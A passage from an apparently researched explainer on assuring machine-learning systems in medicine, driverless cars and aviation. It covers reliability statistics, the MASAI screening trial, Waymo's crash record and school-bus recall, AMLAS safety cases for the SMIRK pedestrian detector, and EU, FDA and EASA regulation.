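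None of these writers thinks accuracy on held-out data is enough. Ghassemi and colleagues want tests on outside data, and reliabilists want evidence of robustness and a record of use.

### Do explanations really cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disputes the premise that using a readable model means giving up accuracy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones on records with meaningful entries, such as age or blood pressure. If many different models can reach the same accuracy on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Underspecification can therefore help a developer who looks for a readable model, although it is a problem for one who picks blindly. Rudin proposes that no one use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable model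 performs equally well.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Caruana's team built another such model for pneumonia. The argument for readable models is harder to apply to scans, because a single pixel has no meaning that a doctor could check. But where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, the performance-first view gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

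Performance can also mean how well a doctor and a model perform together. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make such teams more accurate. Suppose an opaque model is right in 95% of cases and the doctor can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose a readable model is right in only 93%, but the doctor notices and corrects half of its errors without changing any right answers. The team with the readable model is then right in 96.5% of cases. A trial can test whether doctors really do this well, so someone who cares only about performance can accept the argument and ask for that trial.

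Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically absurd, developers can drop the model before exposing patients to it. The researchers also question the comparison with drugs. A diagnostic model may be more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists are allowed to operate because users need to understand how it can fail.

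The comparison with drugs has another weakness. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, and although patients differ, their bodies work in broadly similar ways. A model's behaviour can change with the scanner, the record-keeping software or the hospital's routine, as Zech's X-rays and the Epic sepsis alarms showed. A successful trial therefore supports a narrower conclusion for a model than for a drug, unless testers repeat the model's trial under different conditions.

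### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model can be reliable overall and still be right by luck, like someone who happens to look at a stopped clock when it shows the right time. Users should trust the model only if its answers would also be right in similar situations that could easily have arisen.

Vandenburgh imagines a model that recognises COVID-19 but also labels SARS, a related disease, as COVID-19. In most hospitals it would be reliable, because SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses would be lucky, since a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS. So which situations matter when judging the model depends on where doctors use it.

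This requirement concerns a model's answers in other situations, and it doesn't forbid the model to use an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh illustrates the difference with a tiny model. It receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When both numbers are 1, z is 1.3, and an attribution method would reasonably report that y contributed. But y can never change the answer, so the model is always right. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

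A defender of performance testing can accept most of this and use stress tests to check the similar situations, provided testers think of the dangerous ones. Vandenburgh also draws on the principle that people should act only on what they know, which fits medicine less well because doctors often have to act on probabilities. A surgeon may be right to operate on a tumour with a 30% chance of being malignant, without knowing that it is.

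### Does accuracy carry over to new data?

Developers would have less need of such tests if accuracy on familiar data reliably predicted accuracy elsewhere. In 2021, Miller and colleagues published evidence for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They took many image models that differed in design, training settings and amount of training data, and scored each on familiar data and on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, the scores lay close to a line:

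Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is a function from statistics that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small differences matter most. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets. If a were −0.7 and b were 1, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would score about 72% on the new data, one with 95% would score 83%, and one with 99% would score 95%. All the models would do worse on the new data, but the model that did best on familiar data would still do best on the new data.

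Predicting a model's accuracy at a new hospital from such a line requires labelled cases from that hospital to find a and b. Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, the collection of lymph node tissue in which colour differs between hospitals.

Later studies found cases where the relationship reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2023) trained a more varied set of models and found that some with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. They suggest that earlier studies missed this because conventional training produces models that are too similar. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship. In their experiments,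 more training data didn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

Zech's artificial pneumonia datasets showed a similar reversal, with the held-out AUC rising as the AUC in Indiana fell. But each of those models had different training data, so they don't directly contradict a pattern found mostly among models trained for the same task on the same source. Together, these studies suggest that accuracy on familiar data is a fair guide to accuracy on a new source when the images change in ordinary ways, but a poor one when a strong shortcut stops working. A developer can't tell from accuracy on familiar data alone which of these will happen.

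### How many trials does it take?

If familiar data can't settle the question, the performance-first view has to rely on evidence from actual use. The amount it needs depends on how rare the failures must be. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

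(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 for a model that makes no mistakes on 10,000 cases.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had no higher rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Every death raises the requirement:

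| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even cars that caused deaths at half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. Proving a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers.

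Aviation sets a much harder target of less than one failure per billion flight hours for failures that could destroy an aircraft. By the rule of three, demonstrating this requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing ordinary software to this standard is also infeasible. They also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote, but the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which no feasible amount of testing could establish for such rare failures.

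The human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation is equivalent to about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving at 25 miles an hour. A large taxi fleet can therefore collect meaningful evidence within a few years, but an aircraft maker can't do so before certification. Someone who accepts only measured performance would have to reject new flight-critical software, whether or not it used machine learning, or settle for a much weaker claim about it.

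Even a very long record covers only the conditions in which engineers collected it. If a fleet has never driven in snow, another hundred million dry miles provide no evidence about how it would perform there. The cars' results may also be less independent than they look. A thousand cars running the same software share its faults, so one unusual event, such as a power cut that knocks out the traffic lights, could affect all of them at once.

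Software updates cause a further problem because the derivation assumes that p stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, then receives new software and drives another 10 million, also without a death. For the new version alone, the rule of three supports only a rate below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 27 times the human rate. The old miles count as evidence for the new version only if there is reason to believe that it is no worse.

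Any reason to apply the old version's evidence to the new version has to come from something other than the new version's own record. If engineers changed a single rule and can show that everything else works as before, most of the old evidence probably still applies. Retraining a neural network is harder to assess, since D'Amour's team found that even models trained on identical data can differ in untested conditions. Developers can replay old recordings through the new model and compare its answers, but recordings don't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

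### A trial of AI in breast screening

Breast cancer screening is one area where researchers have tested how AI affects patient outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, whereas the Dutch study described earlier applied its rule to old mammograms. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

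The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on 53,043 women in an AI group and 52,872 in a comparison group, enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

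The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening. This measure is stricter than the number of cancers found at screening, which could rise just because the software detected harmless growths.

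HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because with numbers this small, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

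According to epocrates, a medical reference service, specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI, while sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and significantly higher with it. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses had found 29% more cancers at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 80% with AI.

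Gommers and colleagues didn't need to know which features of a mammogram the software used. If it had relied on a shortcut that made radiologists miss many more cancers, those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers. For a hospital with similar patients and equipment, the interval-cancer results are much stronger evidence than a high AUC or a convincing heatmap.

The trial's sensitivity figures suggest that AI support found roughly 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers anyway, and some might never have harmed the woman. The trial was also too small and too short to show whether AI support reduces deaths.

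The trial tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, so it can't rule out that the software relies on a shortcut that fails on images from another manufacturer's machines. Radiologists also read every mammogram, so the result applies to radiologists working with the software and wouldn't justify letting the software screen women alone.

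### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crash counts calculated from the differences and percentages that the company publishes.

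| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The first row has only three crashes, so the exact reduction is uncertain. If the human figure is correct, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The table counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside the taxi.

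The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Human crash rates vary within a city, so the company's researchers gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate for crashes causing any injury, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. They didn't adjust the rates for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, so those two comparisons may understate the taxis' advantage.

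Average human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so they are easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. But newer cars explain only a little of the difference between human drivers and Waymo's driverless taxis. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021. Taxis also sometimes have nobody inside to injure, but airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

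This record is enough to compare the taxis' safety with that of human drivers on these streets, without inspecting the driving software. Injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% less common with Waymo's taxis than with human drivers. If someone found that Waymo's pedestrian detector relied on a shortcut, the shortcut might still matter in another city, but it would be hard to argue that it made the taxis more dangerous than human drivers where they already operate.

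The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% less common, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% less common and make up almost half of the taxis' injury crashes. The comparison also leaves out motorways, where the taxis have driven too few miles, and includes no city with much snow. Remote staff can advise the software in difficult situations, so the record describes the software and staff together.

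Waymo's taxis haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the taxis cause fewer. That rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles.

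The record also combines all software versions. Waymo acknowledges this and correctly says that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet covered about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months to collect 275 million miles. The steady results over many versions are some evidence that the company's way of developing and checking software works, but weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo relies on a separate review before deployment, not the crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

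A self-driving system with a good crash record can still have a safety fault, as Waymo's taxis did around stopped school buses. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on instead of waiting. The road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November. The software had given more weight to not blocking other vehicles than to waiting for the bus. Waymo updated all affected cars by 17 November.

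Waymo believed that the update made its taxis better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the regulator knew of had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that the update hadn't eliminated the fault, though it doesn't prove that the fault became more frequent, because the period after the update was much longer and the fleet was growing.

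Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from its cars driving past stopped buses, so crash statistics did not reveal the fault. A car that passes a stopped bus rarely hits a child, and even a serious increase in that risk could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles. Tests that present the software with a stopped bus could reveal the fault much sooner. Engineers knew what to change once they learned that the software prioritised traffic flow over waiting, but they still needed to test whether the change worked.

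## How are the checks combined, and what do regulators ask for?

Every check has gaps. A scripted test, for example, covers a stopped school bus only if someone thinks to include one. Safety engineers therefore combine several checks and base their safety argument on all the results.

Evaluation usually stops at accuracy. The National Academies committee adds that researchers tend to evaluate the model on its own, although safety depends on the whole system. For example, a pedestrian detector that would be dangerous to use alone may be safe in a car with a second sensor that catches its mistakes. The committee says there are hardly any methods yet for evaluating complete systems that contain machine learning.

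### Working through scenarios

The division into scenarios that the National Academies propose for driving belongs to a longer process, called scenario-driven development:

1. Engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, including weather, other road users and any attacks the system must withstand.
2. They set an error target for each scenario, based on the harm a mistake would do.
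3. They specify how much training data each scenario needs and how the examples must vary. A trial run shows how accuracy grows with more data, which helps them estimate the amount.
4. They train the model, giving extra weight to errors in the dangerous scenarios.
5. A separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own test cases and measures errors, calibration and novelty detection in every scenario.

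The arithmetic behind an error target can be simple. If a scenario occurs n times over some distance, the model fails with probability p each time, and a failure causes a serious injury with probability h, the expected number of injuries is

R = n · p · h

Suppose engineers accept one serious injury per 100 million kilometres from a particular scenario, which occurs a million times over that distance. If one failure in ten causes a serious injury, the model may fail at most once in 100,000 encounters. If only one failure in a thousand does, the model may fail once in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 tests of that scenario without a failure to show that the model meets the stricter target.

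The second team is separate so that it doesn't inherit the developers' assumptions. If the developers forgot about wheelchairs, their test data will probably lack wheelchairs too. The committee also suggests that several teams write requirements independently, and regards good agreement among the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the teams have the same training and habits.

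The committee wants every component tested for spurious correlations, which are what shortcuts exploit. Besides tests with altered inputs, it wants components to show engineers which inputs drove an answer. But it says that test data and explanation methods must improve before this can work well. It concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

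### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw it as a tree.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such a case for one machine-learning component. It has six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument:

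1. **Scope:** take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the component must meet.
2. **Requirements:** turn these into properties that someone can measure.
3. **Data:** specify and collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning:** train the model and test it internally.
5. **Verification:** test the model on data that had no influence on its development.
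6. **Deployment:** put the model into the system and test the two together.

The guidance illustrates the second stage with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Under the system requirement, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. One measurable requirement is that the box the model draws around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest such box.

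Engineers may have to repeat stages. For example, if verification shows that the model misses people in the rain, engineers may need more data, a different model or a narrower operational domain. Hawkins and colleagues also want the safety case to state its assumptions. One assumption is that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, which a separate case for the vehicle has to establish.

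Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a requirement as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the input, such as daylight and a clean camera, M(i) is the system's output, and G is what the system guarantees about that output. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice engineers try to show that the guarantee holds often enough when the assumptions do:

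P(G holds | A holds) ≥ the agreed minimum

This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for a public road. Burton therefore does not consider a measured failure rate enough by itself. The case should also include evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well monitors and other safeguards stop its errors from causing harm.

### A case for a pedestrian detector

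Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published the full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and the researchers warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They deliberately chose an easy operational domain, with a car travelling at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, by day and in clear weather, and no more than one pedestrian.

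When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A novelty detector then rejects images unlike the training data, and simple rules check that the result is physically plausible. If the network finds a pedestrian and the result passes both checks, the car brakes. The system can fail dangerously by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else. The researchers rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, although they noted that the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

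The top claim is that, within this domain, the car brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The full case has 34 documents and other items of evidence. A shortened version looks like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangers | A hazard workshop and formal inspections by several organisations | A danger that nobody listed |
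| The data covers the domain | 4,928 simulated scenarios with different people, speeds, angles and distances | A kind of pedestrian missing from the training data |
| The detector finds pedestrians | Tests by a separate team, using simulated people absent from the training data | A group of pedestrians whom it misses much more often |
| The car doesn't brake for other objects | Tests with cones, cubes and other shapes | An object it mistakes for a person |
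| The parts work together | 38 simulated encounters, repeated with small random changes | A late reaction, or a real road that differs from the simulator |

The separate team's results show how the sub-claims can conflict:

| | Without novelty detector | With novelty detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
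| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

Without the novelty detector, the system made twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Adding the detector fixed this but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the results table uses 3%. The complete system meets only the 3% limit.

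Borg and colleagues also scored subgroups. They identified children as the most difficult group and showed that the system still met its accuracy limits for children within range. But in their counts, most of the images in which the system missed a pedestrian within 50 metres show a male road worker. He is one of only three people in the verification images, along with a woman in business clothes and a child. The complete system missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images within that range, of which at most 336 show the woman or the child. The other 2,590 or so show the road worker, whom the system missed in about 9% of the images taken at that distance.

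The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so the system met it. But another requirement is that the system identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, and the road worker's results are strong evidence that it doesn't. The novelty detector caused nearly all of these misses. The training data had no road workers, so the detector may have treated his clothing as unfamiliar. Once the detector rejects an object, the system keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake can lead to a long run of misses.

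These figures also illustrate Burton's point about unknown frequencies. The system missed the other two people in about 0.6% of close images. If 2% of the pedestrians a car meets are road workers, the overall miss rate is about 0.8%. Near roadworks, where road workers might make up 80% of pedestrians, the rate would be 7.3%, above the limit. The verification used more than 200,000 pedestrian images, but it can't show how the system would handle a fourth person with a different appearance.

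The tests of the complete system didn't reveal the weakness. The car began braking in all 25 encounters with pedestrians, including four with the road worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two encounters, both times because the person had started no more than 20 metres away, which left too little time to stop. The 25 encounters were selected from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions.

Under AMLAS, the developers would go back to the data stage and add road workers to the data. The verification team would then need another kind of pedestrian to test how the system handles unfamiliar people, since road workers would no longer be unfamiliar.

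### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage engineers to look for evidence that a system is safe and to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they started by asking how the system could cause harm. In a well-known example, the British military's Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

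Supporters reply that a good case includes the arguments against it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Its developers held workshops to find these defeaters, with participants from the British defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The National Academies' separate verification team has a similar purpose.

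SMIRK is evidence for both sides. Its developers had a separate verification team, formal inspections and subgroup tests, and the final safety case still described the requirements as met. But they also published the case's limits and counts, so an outsider can find the problem with the road worker, which would not have been possible from an accuracy figure alone. Defeaters are therefore a reasonable answer to the criticism if someone independent has the data and a reason to look for them. Many companies share their cases only with an assessor or a regulator, who then has to look for the defeaters.

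### Europe's AI Act

The National Academies distinguish legally binding regulations from voluntary standards, which contain more detailed requirements and test methods. Guidance explains what a regulator expects, but a company can usually satisfy the law in another way.

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its rules for high-risk systems cover many of the checks described so far:

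- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. It sets no minimum figure, but the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.
- The technical documentation must give the accuracy for particular groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
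- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after release.

None of these rules applies to a high-risk system yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Until then, AI in a European medical device must satisfy the existing law on medical devices, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after release.

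A company that follows the official standards will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding rules. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development and will have to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements an assessor can check.

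The 2026 regulation also clarifies that a system counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. The provider's description of its product can therefore determine whether the high-risk rules apply through this route. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

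Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I of the Act, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the laws for each sector will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, which contain the duties on accuracy, robustness and oversight. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, such as industrial robots, into the same section, according to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

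### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Many diagnostic models need its authorisation before a company can sell them, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These legal requirements apply whether or not a device uses machine learning.

The FDA gives more specific expectations for AI in draft guidance from January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe their data, test the device on data independent of its development, and report results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. It also covers differences between clinical sites and equipment. If manufacturers rely on monitoring to control a risk, the draft recommends that they describe how they will monitor performance after release.

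The FDA has a separate procedure for planned changes, which matters because evidence about one version of a model may not hold for the next. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, such a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new scanner.
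2. The procedure for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Submitting a plan is optional, but if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the procedure. For example, a manufacturer that wants to retrain on images from a new scanner might commit to keeping sensitivity above 90% in every age group. If the retrained model reached only 86% for patients over 70, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan, even if average sensitivity had improved.

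### Aircraft and cars

According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally works with a developer from early in the development of a safety system, whereas the road safety regulator NHTSA usually becomes involved near the end. European aircraft need certification before they can fly, so demonstrating safety is mandatory, but the methods for doing so with machine learning are newer.

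The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its ideas in a concept paper. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early edition as EASA's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the software assists a human. A second edition in 2024 added systems that work with people as a team. EASA asks developers to define the operational domain, show that the data covers it, test how stable the model is when its inputs change, and monitor the system in service. It also asks for explanations for pilots during a flight, and for engineers and accident investigators. If a model is still too opaque, EASA suggests additional protection, such as a monitor or a backup system.

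In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 regulation also amended European aviation safety law.

For cars, the rules depend on the country. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did with Waymo. European vehicles need approval before sale. The National Academies compare the United Nations regulation for automatic lane-keeping systems to a driving test, because a vehicle must pass a standard set of scenarios before approval.

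Two documents deal with the safety argument itself, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case that covers design decisions, risks, tests and safeguards. The developer must support each claim with evidence and reasoning, and keep the case up to date. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring, and also calls for an assurance argument.

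The table compares these documents. "Case by case" means that the developer must decide what the safety argument needs and justify the choice.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | FDA draft guidance (2025) | EASA concept paper | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Guidance | Guidance | Voluntary standard | Voluntary specification |
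| Subgroup results | Yes, for groups of people | Yes | Coverage of the operational domain | Case by case | Case by case |
| Robustness tests | Yes | Across sites and equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | No specific rule | For measured performance | Yes | Case by case | Case by case |
| Explanation | Enough to interpret the output | Information for users | Yes, for users and engineers | Case by case | Case by case |
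| Monitoring after release | Yes | Where it controls a risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Monitoring after release

These documents agree most on monitoring. The National Academies committee wants safety-critical systems to have built-in monitoring and regular reassessment by auditors, because distribution shift can occur after release. It also proposes an independent, publicly funded body that would receive reports of crashes and near misses, investigate their causes and publish its findings. Companies would then have to correct those causes in systems already in use.

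Existing reporting duties cover only part of this monitoring. A car crash is usually obvious, but a hospital may not know that a model missed a cancer until the patient returns a year later, and even then nobody may link the cancer to the model's error. A manufacturer that waits for complaints will therefore hear about only some errors. To measure the rest, it has to follow patients the model classified as healthy, as the MASAI trial did when it counted interval cancers. Monitoring results also have to be broken down by age, scanner or hospital, as in the original tests.

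### Does anyone have to examine the reasoning?

None of the documents in the table requires a developer to work out, before release, how a neural network computes its answers. The AI Act requires a description of a system's general logic and main design choices, which a company can write without knowing which features the trained model relies on. Its transparency rule concerns whether users can interpret the output. A model that relies on the scanner mark could meet both requirements if nobody had noticed the mark.

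The Act lets some assessors request access to the trained model and its parameters if other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. It doesn't prescribe what they should do with the parameters.

EASA's concept paper comes closest to requiring an examination of the model's reasoning, because it calls for explanations for engineers as well as users. But it is guidance, and it accepts other safeguards where explanations fall short. AMLAS doesn't require such an examination either. Its safety requirements are always based on performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*. A developer can add an examination of the model's reasoning as further evidence, and an assessor can ask for one if a claim is unconvincing without it. Borg and colleagues gave interpretability medium priority for SMIRK, and its models don't explain their outputs.

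## Why are these checks still not routine?

Regulators require some of these checks and only recommend others, which leaves manufacturers and hospitals a lot of choice. Most hospitals test accuracy in some form, but few manufacturers publish evidence of how their products affect patients. Some of the missing checks are technically difficult, while others are possible today but the people who could run them lack the money, access or incentive.

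### What manufacturers and hospitals test

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched a database of medical papers for each device's name together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked them by hand and searched for papers that cited them.

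| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness and quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was related to workflow. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices, but only three of them had trials. The researchers call all 34 trials prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

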